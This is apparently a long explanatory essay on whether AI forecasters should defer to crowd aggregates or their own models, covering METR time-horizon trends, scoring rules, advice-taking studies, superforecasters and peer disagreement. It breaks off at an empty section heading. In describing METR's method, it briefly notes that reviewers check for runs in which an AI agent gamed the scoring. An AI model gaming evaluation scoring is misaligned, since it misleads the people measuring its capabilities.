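# When AI researchers should defer to forecast aggregates over their own models

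## Aggregates, individual models and what it means to defer

People who forecast AI progress often have both their own estimate and an aggregate of many other people's forecasts. Suppose a researcher plots the best monthly scores on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for AI systems) and extends the trend to predict a score of 80% by the end of the year. On a forecasting website, a few hundred people have answered the same question, and their median answer is 60%. The researcher probably knows the field better than most of them, but some of them may have seen similar trends slow before. The researcher has to decide whether to expect 80%, 60%, or something in between.

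The 60% is a forecast aggregate, a single number or distribution computed from many people's forecasts. The 80% comes from the researcher's own model, an individual's account of how AI progresses, which can be a simple trend or a full causal theory. A researcher defers when they give the aggregate some or all of the weight in their final forecast because of who made it, without having checked the reasons behind it.

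### How many opinions become one number

On a crowd platform such as Metaculus, anyone with an account can post a forecast and revise it later. The site displays a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. A tournament has a closed list of participants, a fixed period and usually prizes for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and reported a median for each group of participants. In an expert survey, researchers send questions to people chosen for their knowledge, most of whom answer once, and then take the median or average the respondents' probability curves. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, repeatedly sends its panel new questions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the market price serves as the group's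 probability.

The aggregate depends on which formula is chosen. If five people forecast scores of 50, 55, 60, 65 and 95, the median is 60 and the mean is 65. Neither formula can determine whether the person at 95 is a poor forecaster or the only one who has seen the new training results.

Studies of AI forecasting mostly compare three groups. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. The term comes from the team that the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues entered in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournaments in the 2010s. Domain experts are people the organisers chose for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. The public is a sample of ordinary respondents, useful mainly as a baseline. The researcher with the trend line counts as a domain expert, so the aggregate may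 already include their forecast.

### What an individual's model consists of

Benchmark scores are a poor basis for long-range forecasts. They cannot exceed 100%, and *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody has yet built tests hard enough for the systems of several years from now, so there is no score to forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoided this problem with a measure called the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time.

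METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For some tasks, including most of the long ones, it has to make do with an estimate.) An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it gamed the scoring. Finally METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time t. With h for the 50% horizon and β for how steeply success falls off, one can write the curve as

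p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter time, h divided by 4^(1/β), at which the same curve passes 0.8.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as how long the agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are also self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, much tidier than most jobs.

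On METR's plot the horizon has grown roughly exponentially, which makes the extrapolation easy. If the horizon today is H and it doubles every d years, then after T years it will be H × 2^(T/d). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went through a real case in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about 5 hours. The doubling time over 2019 to 2025 was 212 days, or 0.58 years, so a year's growth gives 5 × 2^(1/0.58), a little over 16 hours. The answer depends heavily on which stretch of the past one uses:

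| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon after a year, starting from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 1.7 | about 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 3.1 | about 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 3.4 | about 54 hours |

Cotra's own January forecast had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. It used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, plus some allowance for the recent speed-up. By early March, Cotra thought the latest year alone would have been a better guide. The formula is trivial, so the forecast depends almost entirely on which period is used to estimate the growth rate.

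Time-horizon trends also depend on how the horizons are measured. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, partly because the estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant, but that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) argues that tasks barely get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.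 If that is right, a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress.

The trend has nonetheless held up. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Drawing on it, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now manage tasks of about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update also covers work that calls for judgment, where the results were different. METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Predicting the automation of AI research from the software trend therefore requires a further assumption.

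An extrapolation also falls short of a forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon to estimate when it will reach a workday, a workweek and a workyear. It resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range of dates, but cautions that the dates hold only if the trend continues. Turning them into a forecast requires a probability that the trend will continue, which the fitted line does not provide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that extrapolation in general assumes continuity, so it cannot anticipate a breakthrough or a plateau.

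Some individuals go beyond extrapolating trends and model causes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does both. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also used a causal model in which AI that automates research speeds up further research. Its median was February 2027 among the runs that matched their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up progress.

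A crowd can forecast the same quantities. On Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a market in which people trade with play money, prices implied an 18% chance of a doubling time under 3 months, 18% for 3 to 3.5 months, and 17% for each of the next two half-month ranges, with the rest on slower rates. The median is a little under four months. But the traders were forecasting the outcome under the market's resolution criteria, the written rules for settling the question. These specify a fitting method and switch to a new METR task suite if METR releases a clear successor. The change from 109 days to 89 that came with the 2026 suite would be enough to move an answer from the 3.5-to-4-month range to under 3 months.

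### Inside view and outside view

Forecasters also call a researcher's own model the inside view, because it works from the details of the case. An outside view ignores those details and estimates the probability from how often similar things have happened. In the benchmark example, the inside view is the trend line plus whatever the researcher knows about upcoming models. For an outside view, the researcher might look at twenty earlier benchmarks that had the same score at the same point in the year and find that seven passed 80% by December, which gives a probability of 35%.

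One person can do both, and careful forecasters usually do, starting from the 35% and adjusting for whatever is unusual about this benchmark. The outside view also requires judgment about which past cases count as similar. It differs from the crowd's view, though the two are easy to confuse. The people behind a median may have reasoned entirely from inside models, and a researcher working alone can take the outside view.

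### Probabilities, intervals and scores

In the benchmark example, 80% and 60% are test scores, not probabilities, and they don't show how far the researcher and the crowd disagree. Suppose the crowd's distribution is roughly bell-shaped around 60%. If its middle half runs from 52% to 68%, the crowd gives about a 5% chance to any score above 80%. If its middle half runs from 45% to 75%, that chance is about 18%, and the researcher's 80% is just on the high side of what the crowd expects.

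A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, and a credible interval is a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. Cotra's 15 to 40 hours is a 60% credible interval because it runs from the 20th percentile to the 80th. A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other percentages, and if their 60% intervals contain the true value about 60% of the time. Checking this takes many resolved questions. A forecaster can be calibrated without being able to tell questions apart, for example by knowing that a third of the questions in a set resolve "yes" and answering 33% to every one.

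Scoring rules reward both qualities. If p is the forecast probability and the outcome o is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the Brier score is (p − o)², and the log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. In both, lower is better. Say the question is whether the top score will pass 70% by December, the researcher says 90%, and the crowd says 60%:

| | Researcher, 90% | Crowd, 60% |
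|---|---|---|
| Brier score if yes | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Brier score if no | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Log score if yes | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Log score if no | 2.30 | 0.92 |

If a researcher forecasts 90% and the crowd forecasts 60%, the researcher has the better expected Brier score only if the true chance is above 75%. The threshold for the log score is higher, about 77%, because it penalizes confident misses more heavily. If the true chance is 70%, the crowd has the better forecast, but the researcher will still get the better score seven times out of ten. The result of one question is therefore very weak evidence about who should defer to whom.

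Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, their expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Fithian used rules of this kind to compare ways of estimating time horizons.

### Deferring by degrees, and for what purpose

Researchers can defer to an aggregate fully, partly or not at all, depending on the weight w they give it. The final forecast is (1 − w) × own + w × aggregate. If a researcher's own forecast is 80 and the aggregate is 60, the final forecast is 80 at w = 0, 75 at w = 0.25 and 60 at w = 1.

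A researcher can move toward the crowd's forecast without deferring to it. Suppose the researcher reads a comment on the forecasting site showing that a tenth of the benchmark's answer key is wrong, checks it, and lowers the forecast to 74. That evidence would have been just as good coming from an anonymous note. The researcher also now has less reason to defer, because the researcher's model already includes part of what the crowd knew, and giving the median the same weight as before would count that part twice. *Independent impression*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, records Gregory Lewis's terms for the two kinds of belief: "credence by my lights", which leaves out the bare fact that other people disagree, and "credence all things considered", which includes it.

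How much to defer also depends on whether the number is meant to express a belief or guide a decision. A belief is the probability a person would bet on after considering all the evidence, including other people's opinions. A decision also depends on the consequences of being wrong. A researcher who believes a probability is 70% may plan as if it were 90% when deciding how hard to make next year's test, because a test that is too easy is worthless and one that is too hard is only inconvenient. METR's test suite became too easy for the newest models in 2026, and METR had to mark measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. People also act on numbers they do not believe, as when an employee who believes 80% follows a lab plan based on 60%.

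The forecast a researcher believes may not be the most useful one to share. Suppose a researcher's own model gives 80%, the crowd on a forecasting site gives 60%, and the researcher moves halfway and posts 70%. That post adds to the site's median only half of what the researcher knew that the others did not, and the other half repeats the crowd's own opinion. Posting 80% would give the crowd more information, but the site scores its forecasters, and a researcher who believes 70% can expect a better score for posting 70%.

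## The case for deferring by default

In the benchmark example, a researcher who defers by default would start from the crowd's 60% and move away from it only for a specific reason, such as news the crowd had not yet seen. The argument for doing so is mostly that averaging forecasts cancels some of the individual errors, which can happen even if the researcher knows more about AI than the crowd does.

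### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose three people forecast benchmark scores of 50, 60 and 95, and the score turns out to be 80. They miss by 30, 20 and 15 points. Their average forecast, 68.3, misses by 11.7, which is less than any of them. In squared terms the individual errors are 900, 400 and 225, with an average of 508, while the squared error of the average forecast is 136. The difference of 372 is exactly the variance of the three forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. The same relation holds for any set of forecasts and any outcome. If θ is the outcome, x̄ the mean forecast and n the number of people, then

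(x̄ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. This follows from writing each person's error as (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − θ), where xᵢ is their forecast, x̄ is the average forecast and θ is the true value, then squaring it and averaging over the group. The cross-term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

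The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts, so it is smaller than the members' average error whenever they disagree. This applies to probabilities too, because the Brier score is a squared error. If the researcher says 90% and the crowd says 60%, the midpoint of 75% scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it does not. Either way, that is 0.0225 better than the average of the two forecasts' scores. Someone who has no idea which forecast is better therefore improves their expected score by 0.0225 by using the midpoint instead of picking one at random.

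But the comparison is with the typical member of the group, not the best one. Had the score come out at 95, the person who said 95 would have been exactly right and the average would have missed by almost 27 points. The identity also covers only the mean, and forecasting sites often display a median. If the forecasts are 60, 60 and 90 and the outcome is 90, the median has a squared error of 900, against 600 for the typical member and 400 for the mean. (A median has the separate advantage that one absurd forecast can't drag it far.)

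Squared error also makes averaging look a little better than it is, because it penalizes big misses so heavily that the average of any two different forecasts has a lower error than the two forecasts have on average. With absolute error, averaging two forecasts helps only when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006) call bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*. If the outcome is 80, forecasts of 60 and 95 bracket it. They miss by 17.5 points on average, but their midpoint of 77.5 misses by only 2.5. The saving from bracketing always equals the smaller of the two errors, here 15 points. Forecasts of 50 and 60 are both too low, so their midpoint misses by 25 points, the same as their average error. The midpoint beats both forecasts only if they bracket the truth and the larger error is less than three times the smaller.

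Many people underestimate how much averaging forecasts can reduce error. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) asked 96 adults to consider five committee members whose forecasts of attendance at a film series miss by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people on average. Asked how far off the average of all five forecasts would be, 67 of the 96 answered 30, which would be right only if all five always erred in the same direction. If their errors were independent and bell-shaped around zero, the average would miss by about 15. The best member, who misses by 10, would still do better, so the choice between the average and a single forecaster depends heavily on whether anyone can identify the best one.

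### When averaging beats choosing

*Strategies for Revising Judgment* (Soll and Larrick, 2009) compares two strategies for a person who has their own estimate and one adviser's: averaging the two, or choosing whichever seems better. The better strategy depends on how likely the person is to spot the better judge, how much better that judge is, and how much the two judges' errors overlap. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) reports that averaging works better in most situations under this analysis. Choosing works better when the difference in ability is large and easy to see, and its advantage grows if both judges share a bias.

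Bednarik and Schultze added the option of unequal weights. Suppose both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, and let m be the adviser's error variance divided by one's own. The best weight on one's own estimate is then m/(1 + m). If the adviser's error variance is a third of one's own, the adviser should get 75% of the weight. In practice people have to guess m, and they may guess too high, which gives their own estimate too much weight.

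Their formulas also apply when a researcher's adviser is a forecast aggregate. The table below gives the error variance of the final forecast as a multiple of the researcher's error variance without the aggregate, so values below 1 are improvements. The last column is for a researcher who uses unequal weights but believes m is three times its true value.

| Aggregate's error variance, relative to the researcher's | Adopt the aggregate | Average the two | Best weights | Weights of an overconfident researcher |
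|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Equal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Three times | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Five times | 5.00 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Simply averaging the researcher's forecast with the aggregate does as well as using the researcher's forecast alone when the aggregate's error variance is three times the researcher's, so that its typical miss is about 1.7 times as large. Ignoring the aggregate is better only when the researcher's advantage is larger than that, and it is much harder to be that much better than the combined forecast of several hundred people than to be that much better than one of them. Even the overconfident researcher gains in every row of the table.

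Averaging a researcher's forecast with the aggregate helps much less when their errors are correlated. If the two are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts the error variance by 10%, compared with 50% if the errors were uncorrelated. At the same correlation, if the aggregate's typical error is 1.25 times the researcher's, the best weight on the aggregate is zero.

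### What people do with advice

Defenders of deferring also argue that people give their own judgment too much weight. Psychologists test this by asking a person to estimate some quantity, showing them someone else's estimate, and asking for a final answer. They then calculate w, the weight the person gave the advice. If someone first guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, sees an adviser's guess of 1830 and settles on 1875, w is 0.4.

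Yaniv and Kleinberger's *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000) reports three studies in which people discounted advice relative to their own opinions. People also revised their view of an adviser unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. In Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), 30 students dated 15 historical events, with a small bonus for accuracy. After dating each event, they saw an estimate from another student, picked at random from a pool of 50. The advisers were about as accurate as the people they advised, so equal weighting (0.5) would have been sensible. The students gave the advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 had a mean below 0.5. The best possible weight for each question, calculated from the true dates, averaged 0.44.

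Although the students moved only a little, their average error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8. Yaniv calculated that adding another 0.17 to the weight on every question would have reduced the remaining error by only 3 to 6%, which was not statistically significant. A researcher who now ignores the crowd would therefore probably get most of the benefit from giving it some weight, and the exact amount matters less.

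An average weight of about 0.3 on advice can come from very different responses. In one of Soll and Larrick's experiments, which Mannes and colleagues describe as representative, people kept their own estimate 36.1% of the time, adopted the adviser's 10.0% of the time, and ended up near the midpoint only 17.5% of the time. Many people were trying to pick the better estimate instead of combining the two, and they usually picked their own.

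People's tendency to give advice too little weight is well established. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality. Telling people how good an adviser is does not fully correct the tendency. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 people judged the direction of moving dots alongside seven artificial advisers, one of them set to be 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant. In one of the two experiments, participants read a description of each adviser's performance and their own, but still gave their own judgments too much weight. They lost the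 most potential accuracy with the better advisers.

It is less clear how far these findings apply to professional forecasters. Most of the experiments used a single anonymous adviser and questions nobody had worked on, and someone who has spent a month on a model of AI progress has better grounds for discounting a stranger's guess. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* also argues that people bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where too much trust can be harmful. That defence of discounting is weaker for a forecasting site with hundreds of contributors and a public record, which is fairly safe to trust.

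### The record of the Good Judgment Project

The largest test of aggregates on real events was a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. University-based teams gave probabilities on the same geopolitical questions, such as whether a leader would lose office by a certain date, and most questions resolved within a year. IARPA compared each team with the unweighted average forecast of a control group. Philip Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, beat that average by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015).

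The control group's average was itself a forecast aggregate, so the project's success is evidence for carefully built aggregates and, if anything, against treating every average as equally good. The project improved on the plain average in three ways.

After its first year, the Good Judgment Project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. Their advantage mostly lasted. The correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next was about 0.65, so the selection had picked up skill as well as luck.

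It also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records. And it extremized the result, which means pushing the average probability toward 0 or 1. A common formula replaces an average p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is greater than 1. At a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. This looks like cheating, but there is a good reason for it. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that justifies moving to 70%. Someone who had both pieces would be at 84%, while the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. If both people had found the same piece of evidence, 70% would be right and extremizing would do harm. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2017), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, built a model of forecasters with partly overlapping information, from which they derived how far one should extremize the average.

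In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants in a forecasting tournament either to trade in prediction markets or to submit probabilities, then compared the two methods' accuracy on 261 events. The simple mean of the submitted probabilities was less accurate than the market price. The combined forecasts of people working in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the result, a step that includes extremizing.

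The project's most famous result needs qualifying. In 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that superforecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. Seth Goldstein and colleagues made the detailed comparison, between the project's forecasts and prices in a prediction market that the intelligence agencies ran for their own staff. The project's best algorithm clearly beat that market, but the project's own prediction market did only about as well as the analysts' market, and the plain average of its forecasters did worse. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin's review of the evidence, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), attributes part of the gap to the method of aggregation. A cleaner test would collect probabilities from the analysts and combine them with the same algorithm.

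The tournament shows that a well-built aggregate of motivated amateurs is hard to beat on short-term geopolitical questions. Questions about AI differ in important ways, and the record of forecasts on them has to be judged separately. A website's median forecast may also be closer to the control group's average than to the winning algorithm.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have argued for something similar without tournament data. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends the equal weight view of disagreement between epistemic peers. Your peer is someone you would have judged, before the disagreement, to be as likely as you to get the question right. If two friends with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race and name different winners, Elga holds that each should think their own answer is 50% likely to be right, because that is the chance they would have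 given beforehand to being right if they disagreed.

Elga's main argument is against favouring yourself in a disagreement. Suppose you and your friend disagree about 100 horse races, and each time you are 70% confident that you are the one who saw correctly. You should then expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and so conclude that you are the better judge of horse races without ever looking up a result. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that the 70% confidence must have been a mistake.

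David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) describes two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen says that, until they have checked, each should become roughly as confident in the other's answer as in their own. He later defended a principle behind this verdict. When I assess how reliable the other person is on the disputed question, I must set aside the reasoning that led me to my side. Otherwise anyone could dismiss any disagreement on the grounds that the other person got the answer wrong.

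The principle is quite restrictive. If a researcher's trend line shows a recent speed-up that the crowd's median does not seem to reflect, the researcher cannot give the crowd less weight for that reason, because whether the speed-up will last is the question in dispute. Discounting the crowd is allowed if most of its forecasts predate a major model release, since its members would accept that reason too.

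Gregory Lewis took the idea further in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Lewis argues that on most questions, people should give almost no weight to the view they find most convincing and should instead adopt an idealised consensus of the experts. Lewis compares brains to measuring instruments. Nobody reading a hundred thermometers would trust one more because it was their own. Lewis adds that people who dismiss the experts as biased rarely ask whether the same bias applies to them.

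If the researcher's forecast counts as one more vote, then with 300 equally reliable people averaging 60 and the researcher at 80, the combined forecast is 60.1. If the researcher's error variance is a tenth of each other person's, the combined forecast is still only 60.6. The researcher's forecast matters more when the crowd shares errors. If the 300 people's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each other and none with the researcher's, an equally reliable researcher should get about 23% of the weight, which raises the combined forecast to nearly 65.

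### Two premises, and the view from inside

As that last calculation shows, the case for deferring depends on the researcher's errors being at least partly independent of the crowd's, and on the crowd's errors being partly independent of each other. In another experiment, Yaniv removed this independence by having the computer generate advice that raised or lowered each student's own first estimate by a fixed number of years. This advice contained no new information, and it reduced the average error only from 65.6 years to 63.4. A crowd that copied the researcher's published trend line would give much the same kind of advice.

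The case also assumes that nobody can tell in advance who will be right. Economic forecasting gives this some support. Mannes and colleagues mention Sung Won Sohn, whom the *Wall Street Journal* named the most accurate of its panel of roughly 50 economists for the second half of 2005. In the next six months, Sohn ranked 34th on GDP growth and 32nd on inflation. But superforecasters' skill persists, which shows that a long enough record on similar questions does identify better forecasters. As a compromise, Mannes and colleagues suggest ranking people by past accuracy and averaging the judgments of the top three to six. They tested this on 40 sets of laboratory estimates and about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists from 1969 to 2009. These small crowds consistently beat the person with the best record, and did at least as well as the whole group's average.

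Few AI researchers have a forecasting record long enough to show that they do better than the crowd. A researcher who is truly closer than the crowd on 60% of the questions where they disagree still has about a one in four chance of being closer on no more than half of 20 such questions. Without a long record, researchers have only their own confidence to go on, and the crowd's members are presumably confident too.

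Researchers can reply that they have more to go on than a feeling. They know that they checked the data and took the question seriously, but they don't know whether the people behind the median did. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey calls this kind of self-knowledge personal information and argues that it can justify trusting your own judgment over a peer's. It explains why you may stand firm if your friend at the restaurant says that each person's share is $450, more than the whole bill. You can rule out that you are joking or drunk, but you can't rule out that your friend is.

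Defenders of deferring can accept this and keep most of their position. Personal information is useful mainly for ruling out gross failures, and a median of several hundred forecasts already protects against one person's joke or typing error. Not being able to see other people's reasons is also no evidence that those reasons are bad. Yaniv proposed that people discount advice because they can see their own reasons and not the adviser's. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (Soll and Mannes, 2011) tested this explanation and another, that people hold inflated beliefs about themselves, and found that neither adequately accounted for the results. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining two other people's, although both groups had the same feedback about past accuracy. That is hard to justify as a careful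 use of private evidence.

Still, people's sense of their own knowledge is somewhat informative. In another of Yaniv's experiments, students who knew more gave less weight to advice, especially when it was far from their own estimate. They were right to, since advice improved their accuracy by only 6%, compared with 27% for students who knew less. A researcher who has done the work can reasonably claim more than one vote in 301, and can find out how much more by recording a forecast and a confidence level before seeing the crowd's number, then tracking the results.

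## The case for relying on one's own model

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks people who know AI well should give superforecasters' opinions about it almost no weight. In a 2026 online post, Larsen called those opinions "basically no update". Larsen is willing to defer to others, such as mathematicians about mathematics or engineers about how cars work. Larsen lists four things that can justify deference: a good record in exactly the right domain, membership of a group strongly selected for being right about that domain, a habit of making correct arguments, and much greater intelligence combined with honesty. Larsen argues that superforecasters fall short on all four on the subject of AI.

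### Whether superforecasters have earned deference on AI

Larsen insists on a track record in exactly the right domain because people with excellent judgment in their own field often have wild opinions outside it. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics, and Larsen says they have consistently predicted too little progress on AI benchmarks. In open forecasting contests about AI, the top scorers Larsen recognised were specialists in AI risk. Larsen concedes that counting only familiar names biases the sample, and that superforecasters may not have entered. Some people object that benchmarks are a poor guide to real-world effects. Larsen doubts that superforecasters would have predicted those effects any better, but knew of no systematic forecasts that could settle the question.

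Strong selection can make up for not knowing someone's record. A person who cannot follow a proof can still trust a mathematician's word on it, because mathematicians check each other's work and those who keep making mistakes don't get far. Larsen thinks the selection of superforecasters is much weaker. One commenter on the post noted that they come from the few people who bother to make a hundred forecasts on a public site, and guessed that 30 to 60% of full-time AI safety staff could qualify if they put in the time. Superforecasters and their peers also vary in quality. In the CSET Foretell tournament, according to Leech and Yagudin's review, a team that included Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than the "top forecaster" team. This doesn't show that AI experts are better than skilled forecasters.

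If someone's arguments have repeatedly changed your mind and held up, you have some reason to trust them even where you can't fully follow their reasoning. Larsen has talked with a few superforecasters about AI and found them smart and reasonable but not very knowledgeable about the subject. They argued mainly from the outside view, for example that new technologies rarely cause extinctions. Larsen thinks this is the wrong base rate because superintelligence would be more like the arrival of a smarter species than an ordinary new technology. Larsen suggests that people who defer to superforecasters on AI meet one and judge whether the arguments are good.

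A former Metaculus employee reported similar conversations, in which forecasters often knew almost nothing of the arguments that AI might be transformative and had no interest in them. Someone else had objected that superforecasters may simply disagree with those arguments. Written reviews would be better evidence than either impression, and Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, has published 17 superforecasters' reviews of Joseph Carlsmith's report on the risk of an AI catastrophe.

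Larsen thinks that, as far as intelligence goes, deferring to superforecasters makes no more sense than deferring to someone with a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Even a large gap in ability is only a limited reason to defer, since many of the cleverest people alive a few centuries ago were superstitious.

These points concern individual superforecasters. Mediocre forecasters can still produce an accurate average if their errors cancel, so Larsen's conclusion also needs a reason to think that forecasters' errors about AI don't cancel.

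### How little a large crowd can add

Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, with error variance s², and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of the sum of their errors is n variances of s² plus n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of their average:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Each person's error has a part that everybody shares, with variance rs², and a personal part, with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging shrinks only the personal part.

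If 100 forecasters each typically miss by 10 points and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average typically misses by about 7.8 points. Each forecaster's error variance is 100, and the average's is 100 × (0.6 + 0.4/100) = 60.4. If their errors were independent, the average would typically miss by 1 point. With a correlation of 0.6, even the average of a million forecasters would typically miss by 7.7. Because 100/60.4 is about 1.7, the average of all 100 is less accurate than the average of two equally skilled, independent forecasters.

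| Correlation between errors | Typical error, average of 5 | Typical error, average of 100 | Independent forecasters the 100 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 1.1 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out this kind of limit for sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred forecasters provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

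A single question can show the same thing. If three people forecast benchmark scores of 50, 55 and 60 and the score turns out to be 80, their squared errors average 642 and the squared error of their average forecast is 625, so averaging removes less than 3% of the error. With forecasts of 50, 60 and 95, it removed 73% because the forecasts fell on both sides of the actual score. In Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Jack Soll, one of the researchers behind the work on bracketing, says forecasters need different perspectives, information and training for this to happen.

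Professional forecasters may not differ enough for averaging to help much. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) used the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey of professional economic forecasters. Simulated crowds of unbiased forecasters beat most of their members almost every time, but the real crowd had only a moderate advantage over its members. The crowd's error also tended to be larger when the forecasters disagreed more. This is consistent with the rule that a crowd's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, because questions that divide people are often harder, and the members' errors can grow faster than their disagreement.

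These points don't make a typical individual better than the crowd's average. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) models judges who may be biased and whose errors may be correlated, and finds that picking one person still beats averaging only if one can almost always pick a highly skilled judge. Under these conditions, a crowd's size is a poor reason to defer to it, but the researcher still needs a reason to think their own forecast is different or better.

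If the researcher is only as accurate as each of the 100 forecasters above but makes errors unrelated to theirs, the best weight on the researcher's own forecast is 38%. It would be 1% if the 100 forecasters' errors were also unrelated to each other. Including the researcher cuts the typical error from 7.8 to 6.1, which no number of extra forecasters like the first 100 could do. But if the researcher's errors have the same 0.6 correlation with everyone else's, the researcher adds no more than another such forecaster would and should get about 1% of the weight. A researcher who has read the same posts and extrapolated the same trend as everyone else may have errors this correlated without noticing.

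### Where shared errors come from

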